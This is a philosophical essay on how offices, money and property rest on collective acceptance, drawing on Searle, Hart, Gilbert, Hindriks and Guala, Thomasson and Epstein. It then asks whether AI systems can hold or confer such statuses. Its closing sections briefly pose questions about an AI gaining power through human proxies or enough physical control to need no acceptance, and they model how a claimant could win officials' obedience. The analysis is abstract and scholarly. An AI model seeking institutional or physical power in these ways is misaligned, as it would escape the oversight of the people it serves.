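# Institutional power from collective acceptance, and whether AI systems can hold it

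## How acceptance creates offices, money, property and authority

Institutional power is the ability to change what other people may, must or can validly do, and a person or organisation has it by holding a status that others accept. For example, a judge can dissolve a marriage, and a finance minister can put a country in debt with a signature. These powers do not come from strength, intelligence or equipment, and both would disappear if people stopped treating the person as a judge or a minister. Collective acceptance is people's shared readiness to treat someone or something as having a status. People can accept a status grudgingly or without approving of it. Physical control, by contrast, is the ability to make things happen, or to stop people, by acting on bodies, machines and places, regardless of what anyone accepts.

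Philosophers have long looked for the source of institutions in something that people do together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) recounts that Thomas Hobbes derived the state from covenants in 1651 and that David Hume traced property, money and government to convention in 1740. John Searle gave the best-known modern account in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and revised it in *Making the Social World* (2010). Whether an AI system could hold institutional power depends on how such power comes about, which Searle set out to explain.

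### One sale, step by step

A city no longer needs one of its vans. An official in the property department signs an order to sell it, the buyer's bank pays the price, and the buyer becomes the owner.

Physically, the signing only leaves ink on paper. If the official signed the same form a day after retiring, the city would have sold nothing. The signature is an order because the signer holds an office, the office carries authority over city property, and the people at the depot and the bank go along with both. The office rests on an appointment, and the appointment on a statute. *A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn, 2012) traces a similar chain for an American president. Barack Obama could command the army because he was president. He was president because the electoral college voted for him in December 2008 and he was sworn in the next month, and those events counted because of the Constitution.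 The Constitution counted because state conventions ratified it between 1787 and 1790, and the votes of nine conventions were enough under Article VII of the Constitution itself. The chain therefore ends in a circle, which rests on a population that takes the Constitution to be valid rather than on any further document.

The bank then pays the city by lowering one account balance and raising another. Searle points out in *Human Social Reality and Language* that most money has no physical existence beyond a record, typically magnetic traces on a computer disk. These traces have no purchasing power of their own. The city accepts the higher balance as payment because its staff and suppliers will accept it in turn.

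The van doesn't have to move or change physically when the buyer becomes its owner. It may even still have the city's crest on the door. But the buyer may now sell or scrap it, the city's drivers may no longer take it out, and someone new owes any tax on it.

### What the account consists of

The ink, the disk and the position of the van are what Searle calls brute facts, which can exist without any institution. The paper's status as an order and the buyer's ownership are institutional facts, which depend on institutions. His rough test for a brute fact is whether it could have held if there had never been any conscious beings. The earth could still have been the same distance from the sun, but there could have been no five-dollar bills.

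Institutional facts depend on collective acceptance, but they are not matters of opinion. A clerk can be wrong about whether the city still owns a van, for example. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, accounts for this by distinguishing two senses of "objective". Money exists only because of people's attitudes, but anyone can check whether a given piece of paper is money, and can get it wrong. The attitudes themselves are ordinary facts about minds, so the explanation is not circular at this level.

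Searle builds institutional facts out of three ingredients, the first of which is collective intentionality. "Intentionality" is the philosophers' word for the way beliefs, desires and intentions are about something, and it is collective when people have it in the form "we intend" or "we believe". A violinist in an orchestra plays her part as part of the orchestra's performance of the symphony. If she were practising at home and a stranger next door happened to play the same piece in time with her, the sounds might match but the two would not be playing together. Even a prizefight requires this kind of cooperation, unlike an assault in an alley. Many philosophers have tried to construct "we intend" from "I intend" plus beliefs about what the others intend and believe. Searle holds that no set of such beliefs adds up to a sense of acting together, though he also denies that there is a group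 mind, since each "we intend" is in some individual's head. The dispute matters little to the case of the van, because the sale needs shared attitudes whether or not they can be analysed into individual ones.

The second ingredient is the assignment of function. People can use a log as a bench because of its shape, but some functions depend on people's acceptance. Searle illustrates this with a parable about a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people still treat the line as a boundary that they are not supposed to cross. The stones now do what the wall did, but only because people accept that they mark a boundary. This is a status function, a function that a person or thing, such as a president or a banknote, can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status.

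The third is the constitutive rule, which makes possible the activity it governs. "Drive on the right" only regulates driving, which people could do without the rule, but they could not play chess without the rules of chess. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a document with the right signature (X) counts as an order of sale (Y) under the law of this city (C).

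Searle argues that the formula can account for governments and banks, though he grants that it looks too thin when stated so simply, because the rule can apply to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as a contract. In the sale, ink counts as a signature, the signature counts as an order, and the order together with the payment counts as a transfer of ownership. Statuses also connect across institutions. Searle's salary came from a university, went into a bank account and paid his taxes and credit card bills, and nearly every noun in that sentence names a status. One status is therefore hard to hold without others. An owner who could not sign a contract, have an account or appear in court would own things only in a weak sense.

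### What a status lets its holder do

People assign statuses because statuses carry powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorizations. Searle calls these deontic powers. He gives their basic form as "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is a person and A an action, and he treats an obligation as a negative power. This formula builds on the "counts as" formula. For example, someone who meets certain conditions counts as president of the United States, and once people accept that, they accept that this person may command the armed forces and must deliver a state of the union address.

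Deontic powers give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. The depot manager may have wanted the van for years, but he still has a reason to hand it to the buyer, and so long as he recognises that reason and acts on it, nobody needs to supervise him. Institutional power therefore takes much less effort to use than physical control. A signature can move a van or an army because people treat it as settling what they ought to do. People can also recognise an obligation and ignore it, as Searle (2015) acknowledges in *Status functions and institutional facts*.

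Some statuses only authorize people to use an ability they already have. A surgeon could operate without authorization, for example, and an examiner can test her skill before she receives it. By contrast, Searle observes that the power of a president or a banknote begins with collective acceptance. The official who sells the van has this second kind of power, so a stranger's sale orders would not sell it even if they were far better drafted.

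### Statuses with nothing underneath

The philosopher Barry Smith noticed that a status often exists without an object or person for it to attach to, although the formula "X counts as Y" seems to require such an X. A corporation has officers, shareholders and a postal address, but no building or group of people is the corporation. Money in a bank also lacks an X, and in an exchange with Searle published as *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith extended the point to property rights, debts and obligations. Searle accepted it for corporations and bank money, but replied that the powers in these cases go directly to the people involved, much as a player in blindfold chess has a queen without having a piece of wood. The law can thus create a legal person, something that can hold rights and duties in its own name, "out of nothing". Acceptance can also create a status without a prior rule,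 as when a group that says "we had better not decide until Sally gets here" is already treating Sally as the boss.

Searle's 2010 book explains all of these through one kind of speech act, the declaration. A statement is supposed to match the world, and an order is supposed to get the world to match the words. A declaration does both at once. A chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" adjourns the meeting by representing it as adjourned. American banknotes carry the words "This note is legal tender", and Searle remarks that the officials responsible were making the notes legal tender, not reporting a fact or giving an order. The general formula, as Testa reports it in *Ontology of the False State*, is that a group or a single speaker brings a status function Y into being in a context C by declaring that it exists there.

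On this view, a status exists only if someone represents it, in words or other symbols, because no physical fact marks it. A dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but not that he has scored a touchdown. People must also keep representing the status after it is created. Every time someone introduces the president as the president, they help maintain the office a little, and revolutionaries who want to abolish ranks take care to change the forms of address, as the Russians did with "comrade".

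Critics doubt that the revision adds much. Gouvea, in *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions*, argues that the account based on declarations still depends on the older one based on recognition, and covers fewer cases than a repaired version of the older account would. Testa objects that the whole account depends on recognition, which Searle never explains. Both seem right to the extent that a declaration creates nothing unless others accept it, as when someone declares himself emperor and nobody agrees. The declaration specifies what the status is, but any force the status has comes from acceptance.

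### Going along without approving

Searle wrote in 1997, in a passage that Flynn quotes, that people often go along with institutions they disagree with or would like to destroy: "Acceptance, in short, does not imply approval." He was answering some readers who took "acceptance", which sounds like consent, to mean a happy consensus without dissenters. A status can hold even where everybody thinks it is bad. By 2010 he was using the word "recognition", which, as Times Higher Education's review of *Making the Social World* notes, leaves room for reluctance. According to Testa, the book uses the two words as synonyms, so the change is more in wording than in doctrine. But "recognition" suits the facts better, since a republican who answers a summons issued in the king's name recognises the court, and helps to keep it going, without approving of the monarchy.

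The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a whole political order that worked this way. In Flynn's account of Havel, people under late communism had to act as if they believed the official doctrines, whether or not they did, and by doing so they sustained the system.

Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, objects that the theory draws on democratic societies and that collective acceptance fails to explain dictatorships. The objection would be decisive if acceptance meant endorsement. It is weaker if acceptance only means going along with an institution, but acceptance in that sense covers enthusiastic, resigned and frightened people alike, so it explains little about why they go along. Searle himself remarks that just about all known political systems back their institutions with police and soldiers. Rival theories also differ over whose acceptance counts and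 what it consists of. Some start from how people coordinate, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* traces to David Lewis.

Flynn partly explains why people accept institutions. People seldom justify an important institution with "because we say so". Ancient Egyptians obeyed the pharaoh as a descendant of the sun god, and the American founders appealed to truths they held to be self-evident. Such beliefs can determine who can hold a status even if they are false. A population convinced that only the sun god's descendants may rule will not readily accept anyone else, however able.

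### The owner and the thief

Suppose that a thief drives the van out of the depot before the buyer comes to collect it. The thief can now use the van for anything a van can physically do. The buyer still has title, which is the accepted right to a thing as opposed to physical possession of it, and can report a theft, demand the van back from whoever has it, or sue. The thief can hand the van over for cash but has no ownership to transfer. Most thieves know this, and they change the number plates and forge the papers because a thief has to look like an owner to get the full use of a stolen van.

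The same division applies to land. Searle notes that being the first to occupy a field can be a brute fact, but it gives no right until a rule counts the occupation as ownership. Under the American Homestead Act of 1862, a settler who lived on, built on and farmed 160 acres for five years became the owner. These acts led to ownership only because federal law gave them that effect.

Some cases fall in between, where only some people or institutions accept a status. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto. In countries such as Egypt, many people have no deeds to land that their neighbours fully acknowledge as theirs. Their rights work locally, but the state cannot tax them as owners and banks will not lend against the land, because both require official proof.

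The same distinction applies to offices. A clerk who breaks into an official's room at night and sits at her desk has her chair and rubber stamp, but he does not hold her office. If he stamps an order and the depot releases a van, it does so only because the staff mistook the order for hers.

### What is left when acceptance goes

People have to build a wall and find it useful, but once it is up, its mass stops people and animals whether or not they recognise it as a boundary. A line of stones around a village stops only those who treat it as a boundary. If the villagers and their neighbours all stop doing so, the stones remain but the boundary no longer exists, because it consisted only in their treating the stones as one. Searle argues that for features of this kind, seeming to be a thing is a condition of being it.

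Statuses can still be stable from one minute to the next. A promise binds while everyone concerned is asleep, and a currency keeps its value when one person refuses to believe in it. Statuses often survive physical damage too. If a government burned every banknote, people could still pay by card. Statuses fail when enough of the people who act on them stop doing so, as when shops refuse the notes or the depot throws away the order. At that point, as Searle puts it, "your power is not worth a damn", and the former holder keeps only the physical control she already had. A dismissed official in a property department has very little, but an AI system that already ran machines, networks or power stations could have a good deal more.

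This leaves three questions about AI. Can an AI system hold an office, money or property in its own name, with people accepting it as the official or owner? If people won't accept it, can it get the same results through a person or company that holds the status while the AI makes the decisions? And could it gain enough physical control that it didn't need acceptance at all?

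## Whose acceptance is needed, and how much

The sale of the van goes through even though most of the city's residents never hear about it and so have no opinion on it. Only a bank clerk, the depot manager, the buyer and perhaps an auditor deal with it. So it is not obvious whose acceptance an institution needs, or what that acceptance must involve. The answer matters most for an unusual claimant, such as an infant heir or an AI system, because some people will readily accept it and others won't.

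### The community, a committed group, or the officials

Searle's 2010 definition, which Gouvea quotes, requires "the community in which the function is performed" to accept a status. Members can contribute to that acceptance in different ways. In Gouvea's example of a reading group, one student joins because she likes her classmates and knows nothing about the book, while another wants to read the book and doesn't know some of the members. Both help to create the group, but a one-year-old who says yes to the invitation does not, because the child can't recognise what the others are setting up.

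The community need not be unanimous. Amie Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, allows that a group may accept something that some of its members do not, though most of them surely must, at least in their role as members. She doesn't put a figure on "most". On this view, an unusual claimant needs acceptance from most of a large group, but the exact threshold is vague. It could be mayor of a town even if some residents didn't treat it as mayor, but not if most didn't, even if it had a certificate.

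Margaret Gilbert requires something stronger, but a smaller group can supply it. As Thomasson summarises her account in *Social Entities*, a collective intention belongs to a "plural subject", which individuals form by undertaking a joint commitment. Gilbert's best-known example is two people walking together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other may fairly object, and neither can call off the walk alone, though each could drop a private plan alone. A crowd usually lacks such a commitment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gilbert hesitates to call crowds social at all. Tuomela (2003), in *Collective Acceptance, Social Institutions, and Social Reality*, similarly holds that in standard cases people act as group members, and for the group, when they accept a status, and that they must be collectively committed to what they accept.

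On either view, a small group can give an unusual claimant a status for the group's own purposes. Twelve councillors who jointly commit to treating someone as their chair owe it to one another to continue, even if one of them changes their mind. But the commitment doesn't bind anyone outside the group, such as the bank that would need to honour the chair's signature.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system depends on acceptance by its officials. In his account, every legal system has a rule of recognition, such as "whatever Parliament enacts is law", which officials use to decide what counts as law. The rule exists because judges and other officials follow it, treat it as a common standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it, not because a higher law makes it valid. Ordinary citizens need only obey the resulting laws for the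 most part, and may do so out of fear. Hart thought a society in which only officials accepted the rules would be deplorable, and compared its citizens to sheep that might end in the slaughterhouse, but he held that it would still have a legal system.

An unusual claimant therefore has far fewer people to persuade. If judges, registrars and ministries treat its appointment as valid, it holds the office, and the public only has to comply. By the same reasoning, a pretender with popular support but no recognition from any court or ministry holds no legal office.

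The three answers suit different statuses, so they conflict less than they seem to. Officials can declare banknotes legal tender, but the notes are of little use unless shopkeepers take them. A chess club's president needs acceptance only from the club's members. As a rule of thumb, a status needs acceptance from the people whose conduct it is supposed to change and from whoever settles their disputes.

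Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, explains obligations by prescriptions that a group shares and that its members are disposed to enforce by watching for breaches and punishing or blaming offenders. In his example, Belinda borrows a drill from Larry and promises to return it by Friday. If she decides to keep it, she is still obliged to return it, so her obligation can't be the same thing as her intention. Larry's expectation of getting the drill back wouldn't by itself give him a claim to it either.

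Different audiences can also disagree about a status for generations. The Meriam people lived on Mer Island under their own land customs before Britain colonised Australia, but the state of Queensland maintained that native title had never existed there. In 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No. 2)*, the High Court of Australia considered the islanders' permanent buildings, named villages and customs about who lived where, and ruled that native title could exist. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, asks whose conception of law should be used to judge such customs. The islanders' acceptance had given them a working system of land tenure, but they could not enforce it against Queensland until the High Court accepted it too.

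### Expectations without a shared attitude

All of these views require some people to share an attitude to the status. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, argue that mutually supporting expectations may be enough. They start from the fact that many official rules have no effect. A French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers was still on the books in 2010, although no one had tried to enforce it for a long time. On many American highways the posted limit is 65 miles per hour, but police tolerate speeds up to about 75 and drivers keep roughly to that. The effective limit is 75, because drivers have a reason not to exceed it and the police have a reason not to stop anyone driving slower.

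A pattern of this kind is an equilibrium, a set of actions, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Hindriks and Guala use this idea from game theory to build a simple form of property. Two people want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both keep off, each gets 1. When each player makes a definite choice instead of choosing at random, there are two equilibria. Exactly one person uses the land in each, but nothing in the situation determines which person. The players can decide by a signal that both can see, such as who got there first. If each is first about half the time, each averages 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the signal while the other follows it.

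Some animals do this too. When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Hindriks and Guala describe an institution as a set of "rules in equilibrium". They deny that butterflies have institutions, because a butterfly can respond only to who came first, whereas people can represent their rules in symbols and switch to different ones.

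Hindriks and Guala then argue that this also covers Searle's constitutive rules. Take the rule that whoever occupies land first has the right to its exclusive use. Introducing the word "property" splits it into two rules: land that a person occupies first is her property, and if land is her property, she has that right. The word saves a great deal of explanation, but people could drop it and behave exactly as before. They define collective acceptance as whatever mental states an institution needs, and ordinary preferences and expectations may qualify. In *Understanding institutions* (2015), their reply to critics, they add that they do not claim coordination requires collective intentions, or even common knowledge.

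The economist Kaushik Basu applies similar reasoning to law in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). A new statute leaves everyone physically able to do what they could do before. It changes behaviour by changing what people expect one another to do. The police officers and judges who are supposed to enforce it also act on these expectations.

If this is right, a claimant needs people who each expect the others to comply, and who do best by complying if the others do. No one has to believe in its right to rule. The claimant's traits matter only if they affect what people expect of each other or what they gain and lose.

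### Searle's reply

Searle replied in 2015 that such accounts leave out the rights they need to explain. The strategies in the land game are instructions: use the land if you came first, and keep off if you didn't. But an owner has a right to her land without being under any instruction to use it, and no set of instructions entails a right. Hindriks and Guala's one-sentence summary of the strategies does mention a "right", but Searle accuses them of smuggling it in. He also thinks first occupation is a better rule for bus seats than for land.

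Searle then compares driving with promising. Leaving the police aside, an American driver keeps right only because everyone else does. If promises worked the same way, a person's only reason for keeping them would be that other people keep theirs, which he considers plainly false. For all he knows, most people break most of their promises, but that would not release anyone else from theirs. He also thinks the equilibrium account fits property poorly. People recognise property rights even where ownership is massively unjust and the arrangement does not benefit everyone, and he doubts that anyone could establish whether several billion people are in equilibrium.

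The argument refutes the claim that an obligation is only a pattern of expectations, but it does not show that obligations could survive without such a pattern. Searle himself agrees with Kant that promising would cease to exist if everybody always broke their promises. Hindriks and Guala say that their theory should be compatible with different accounts of what makes people override selfish desires, so they leave room for obligations without explaining them. Hindriks has since worked on a theory of how social norms can motivate people when there are no sanctions.

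Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, defend Searle against Guala's later work, but their defence brings the two sides closer. They argue that a red traffic light can coordinate drivers only because people treat red as meaning "stop", which the colour does not mean by nature, so even a coordination signal may depend on people having given something a status. But they also say that the acceptance Searle had in mind includes people's shared belief that others will take banknotes. On that reading, Searle explains what people accept when they accept a status, and the equilibrium theorists explain why they keep accepting it. Both matter to a claimant, since officials who obey only because their colleagues do will stop when they expect their colleagues to stop, while officials who think they owe obedience may hold out longer.

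### A rule and the cases under it

A newly printed banknote in a sealed crate is already money, even though nobody has inspected or accepted that particular note. People have accepted a general rule about notes of that kind, and this note falls under the rule.

Thomasson separates such general rules from decisions about a single thing, as when two peoples accept a particular river as their border. She adds rules that create new things, such as the rule that filing the right papers creates a company. Her condition for objects and people in *Realism and Human Kinds* is roughly that something is money, for example, exactly when it meets certain conditions and people collectively accept that whatever meets those conditions is money.

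A community can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient, because its acceptance makes them sufficient, but it can be wrong about whether a given thing meets them. Suppose a people accepts as king whoever pulls a certain sword from a stone, and a foreigner passing through pulls it out and leaves. Thomasson observes that the people now have a rightful king without knowing it.

A king whom nobody obeys has little of a king's power. For many offices, the conditions for holding the office include acceptance of the individual. A president must take the oath and people must regard that person as president, and a couple marry only if they and the official accept that they are marrying. Thomasson treats this as a difference in the conditions for a status, not as a different way of creating one. But the difference is large for an unusual claimant, because nobody has an occasion to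 object when a general rule confers a status automatically.

In *Social Objects Without Intentions*, Epstein (2013) argues that formulas like Thomasson's conflate two questions. The first is what makes a particular piece of paper a dollar. On Searle's rule, the answer is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, and Epstein calls this the ground of the fact that the bill is a dollar. The second is why being issued by that bureau makes anything a dollar. Searle's answer would be that Americans collectively accept the rule, and Epstein calls whatever puts a rule in place its anchor. Acceptance of the rule is not one of the conditions that the bill itself has to meet.

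Epstein illustrates the point with cowrie shells, which many societies have used as money without minting or marking them. Where people have adopted the rule that cowries are money, a shell only has to come from the right species of snail to count. A nineteenth-century West African treasure hunter could have correctly mapped the money lying on the sea floor, although no one had ever touched it. Epstein also thinks that philosophers exaggerate the role of attitudes in anchoring rules, so he would not treat Searle's answer about the dollar as final.

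To decide whether a claimant holds an office, we have to know both whose acceptance is needed to keep the rule for that office in place and whether the claimant meets the rule's conditions. The people who accept the rule may never have heard of the claimant. For instance, a constitution's requirements for judges can rest on the acceptance of millions of people who could not name a single judge.

Some social facts need no acceptance of their own. Thomasson's example is a recession, which can happen in a society where nobody has the concept of one. The purchases and dismissals that contribute to it depend on accepted rules about money and employment, but the recession is only their combined result. Bias in hiring can arise in the same way without anyone intending it. A person or organisation can therefore acquire a great deal of influence that nobody accepted. A lender that buys up most of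 a town's mortgages needs people to accept its title to each one, but nobody has to accept its dominance over the town. That dominance is not a status and gives the lender no rights beyond those in the mortgages.

### An occupant whose nature nobody knows

Suppose that in a certain town, whoever wins the most votes and takes the oath becomes mayor. The winner has lived there for years under an assumed name, and nobody knows who she really is. If the rule has no condition about names or origins, she is the mayor, and learning her identity later would not change that she was. If the rule also requires citizenship and she is not a citizen, she only appears to be the mayor, however well she does the job.

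A counterfeit note can pass from shop to shop and buy groceries for as long as nobody checks, but it was never money, and whoever holds it when someone does check bears the loss. A genuine note can pass inspection even if it looks odd. Courts in common-law countries are sometimes more lenient about offices, upholding the acts of a "de facto officer" whose appointment turns out to be defective in order to protect people who relied on those acts. This does not give the officer a right to the office.

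Rules for offices often contain exceptions that nobody checks until there is a dispute. Thomasson cites Hart's argument that legal concepts are "defeasible". For example, a signed agreement may look like a contract but not be one because someone signed under duress. Similarly, an apparent officeholder may not actually hold the office because of an unmet condition that everybody took for granted. If the rule doesn't cover a case because its makers never imagined such an occupant, the question may stay unsettled until a court or some other accepted authority decides it.

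False beliefs about the occupant do not by themselves cancel people's acceptance, as with the pharaohs. Mäkelä and colleagues hold that people can be badly mistaken about their own institutions and still sustain them by how they act. But people may withdraw acceptance that rests on a mistake once they discover it. The townspeople may disown a mayor who deceived them, or look for a lawful way to remove her, even though she met every condition when she took office.

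They might also find out that she is not a citizen and carry on as before. If the clerks, courts and banks all did this for her and for the next non-citizen, the citizenship requirement would still be in the charter but, like the 65 on the road sign, it would no longer be the effective rule.

### Obedience as a game

An invented example shows how much can depend on expectations. A hundred officials must each decide whether to obey a new claimant to an office. An official who obeys gains 1 if enough of the others obey too, because the claimant can then reward her. If too few obey, she loses 3 for backing a failed usurper. An official who refuses gets 0 in either case.

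| | Enough others obey | Too few others obey |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | −3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance, in one official's judgment, that enough others will obey. Her expected gain from obeying is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3), or 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is greater than 3/4. If p is 90%, she expects to gain 0.6, and if p is 60%, she expects to lose 0.6.

Universal obedience is stable because an official who refused alone would get 0 instead of 1. Universal refusal is also stable, since an official who obeyed alone would lose 3. The game has the same structure as the stag hunt, also discussed by Hindriks and Guala, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch smaller game alone. Refusing, like hunting alone, is safe whatever the others do. Obeying makes sense only if an official can count on the others to obey, so a claimant needs a signal, such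 as a swearing-in or a court ruling, that all the officials can see and know the others can see. Coups also depend on changing what officials expect of each other.

The threshold of 3/4 applies to the chance that enough others obey, not to the share of officials who are willing. Suppose "enough" means at least 60 of the other 99 officials, who decide independently. If each is 55% likely to obey, the chance of reaching 60 is only about 15%, which is too low to make obeying worth the risk. If each is 70% likely to obey, the chance is about 98%. A modest change in how likely officials think their colleagues are to obey can therefore turn general refusal into general obedience.

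The table doesn't describe the claimant, which could be a general, a child or a machine. If the numbers were the same, the calculation would be too. The claimant's nature matters only if it changes the payoffs or what the officials expect of one another. Those expectations alone can decide the outcome. For example, a hundred officials who have no objection to the claimant will all refuse it if each believes that the others object.

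The payoffs can also include the sense of obligation that Searle finds missing from equilibrium accounts. If officials believe they owe the claimant obedience, and doing their duty adds 1 to their payoff whatever the others do, obeying gives 2 or −2 and the threshold drops from 3/4 to 1/2. If instead they find the claimant so objectionable that obeying lowers the original payoffs by 2, obeying gives −1 at best. Refusing is then better even for an official who is certain that everyone else will obey, so universal obedience is no longer stable.

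## Whether an AI can hold a status or help to confer one

In the obedience game the claimant has no work to do, so the officials can decide whether to obey it without asking what kind of thing it is. But most real offices involve work. A mayor has to make decisions, sign orders, stay within the limits of her office and explain herself when something goes wrong, and people may refuse to accept a claimant they think can't do these things. An AI system might also be one of the officials whose obedience helps keep someone else in office.

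### A banknote, a traffic light and a registrar

A banknote has a status, but the power to buy goods belongs to whoever holds the note, and nobody blames the note for how it is spent. A traffic light issues directives and may use sensors to determine when drivers must stop, but a driver who runs a red light breaks a rule that a legislature made. The light can't change the rule or excuse the driver, and it has no duty to explain its signals.

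A registrar of companies holds an office. She can refuse an application that looks fraudulent, and her refusal changes what the applicant may do. She has discretion, because the rules don't settle every case. She also has duties, such as treating similar applications alike, and a court can require her to justify a refusal.

Software that rejects applications with missing fields, however sophisticated, is a device like the traffic light as long as people regard its rejections as the registrar's decisions. It would be closer to an office-holder if people treated its own judgement as settling the matter and addressed their complaints to it. So whether an AI system is a device or an office-holder depends partly on what it can do and partly on how people treat it.

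Holding an office is also different from exercising it. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday, and a council governed in his name. People can evidently give an office to someone with none of the relevant abilities if others do the work. An AI that held an office in this way would have the title but no power of its own. To exercise the office, the AI would have to form intentions, perform official acts such as declarations, have duties and answer for what it did.

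### Intentions and declarations

Searle denied that a computer could have intentions. In his best-known argument, he imagines someone who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside the room think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands nothing. Searle concluded in Scientific American (1990) that computers likewise only manipulate formal symbols, so running a program is not enough to guarantee understanding or thought.

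In Searle's second argument, as Preston reconstructs it, computation means manipulating symbols, but physics alone does not make anything a symbol, so something is a computer only because someone has assigned it that role. A computer is in this respect like the line of stones that serves as a boundary. Searle applied the same reasoning to information in his 2014 reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the information in a conscious mind exists whatever anyone else thinks, while the information in books and computers depends on the conscious people who use them. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that same year that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

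These arguments depend heavily on consciousness. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor objects that Searle's comparison of human thought with a spell-checker can't show that computers could never have psychological states.

Even if Searle is right, he granted in a passage quoted in the same discussion that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. Nobody cares, for example, whether a computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious. But if people fear a malicious superintelligence, he thought, it matters whether the malice is real. Official acts seem closer to flying the aeroplane. The rule "X counts as Y in context C" puts no limit on what X can be, so people could accept that a certain output from a certain system counts as refusing an application to form a company. The applicant would then have no company, even though nothing in the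 system meant to refuse one. Online shops already conclude sales in this way when no staff are working.

Searle could reply that the shop's owner makes the sale and the software is only her tool. This is plausible when a person has set the prices and knows roughly what the software will do. It is less plausible when people agree in advance to accept whatever a system decides about cases none of them has considered, because none of them made the decision, even though their acceptance gives it force.

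Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives an account of agency on which the system itself could have made it. List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and List argues that companies, courts and states satisfy it. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by ascribing goals to them. If they can't explain the behaviour in any other way, List says, we have a provisional reason to think the goals are real. We have no such reason to ascribe goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group, because doing so would explain nothing.

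List therefore regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. If a company can intend to open a factory, then not being alive doesn't by itself prevent a computer from having intentions. A critic has to point to something that companies have and computers lack, most obviously human members.

Declarations also require language. In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that chatbots built on large language models have enough command of it to count as social agents. AbuMusab counts a chatbot as able to converse if it gives coherent and relevant replies, keeps doing so for a reasonable time when the conversation takes unexpected turns, and succeeds often enough, suggesting that about 70% of the time may be enough. In tests that AbuMusab cites, GPT-4 recognised implied answers, such as "I have to babysit"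 in reply to "Are you coming to the party?", 84% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% for people. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then.

AbuMusab adds that people must accept the exchange as a conversation. If everybody regarded a chatbot as a search engine that returned one result at a time, it would not be a social agent, however good its answers were. Acceptance is not enough on its own, since treating a teddy bear as a conversational partner does not make it one. AbuMusab explains this with Epstein's distinction between grounds and anchors. A chatbot's ability to converse is the ground for its being a social agent, and people's attitudes and practices are the anchor that makes this ability sufficient.

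The argument needs no assumption about consciousness, but it falls well short of showing that an AI can hold an office. AbuMusab separates social agency from moral agency, and allows that infants and animals can have social agency without moral agency. Being good at conversation doesn't give someone a registrar's power to refuse an application. To give a chatbot that power, people would have to accept a further rule about who can be registrar.

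### Duties

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, thinks that robots cannot hold institutional roles. He grants that two robots could load a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other and neither in charge. If they did such work regularly, they might occupy what he calls an organisational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. An institutional role differs because it carries rights and duties, many of them moral. For example, a police officer's right to arrest people derives partly from the community's security, the good that policing is supposed to provide.

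Miller argues that robots can't recognise moral considerations and so can't have the duties that define an institutional role. A commanding officer has authority over a soldier because the soldier can understand an order as something he ought to obey, but she can only control a robot, as she controls a truck. Miller therefore calls robots "immune to institutional authority".

Miller gives two main reasons for thinking that robots can't fill these roles. One is that people choose a robot's ultimate ends, while institutions constantly have to work out what their own ends mean. In 1945 the American government had to decide what winning the war required. President Truman, his generals and the scientists who built the atomic bomb contributed to the answer, and nobody could have predicted it from earlier wars. The argument is somewhat persuasive for presidents and generals, but less so for a registrar,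 whose ends come from a statute. AI agents in 2026 routinely turn vague instructions into specific aims, which is at least part of what Miller says robots can't do.

Miller's other reason is that a robot can follow only a substitute for a moral rule. A designer might replace "do not kill innocent people" with "do not fire at anyone without a weapon or a uniform". Spies and terrorists get around this rule by disguising themselves. The moral rule also depends on other moral rules, since whether a risk to civilians is acceptable depends on whether the attack is necessary and proportionate. Miller doubts that a programmer could capture these connections in precise instructions.

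This is a good objection to machines that apply precise rules in narrow settings, which is how Miller describes robots. It doesn't fit language models, which can discuss necessity and proportionality together without a list of rules, though they may still judge badly. Miller limits his claims to existing robots and their near successors, so he doesn't rule out better later machines.

Part of Miller's argument is that acting from duty requires caring, which combines beliefs, intentions and emotions. He argues that a robot might comply with the rule against killing, but not for the sake of the rule, because robots lack consciousness and emotion. If he is right, a machine without feelings can't have moral duties, however well it reasons.

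But offices often require less than this. Banks and trust companies, for example, act as executors of wills. They owe duties to the heirs and can fulfil them well or badly, although a company has no feelings. Such cases fit List's definition of a moral agent as one that can judge what is right or permissible and respond appropriately to those judgements. Companies do this through compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can influence them by giving them reasons.

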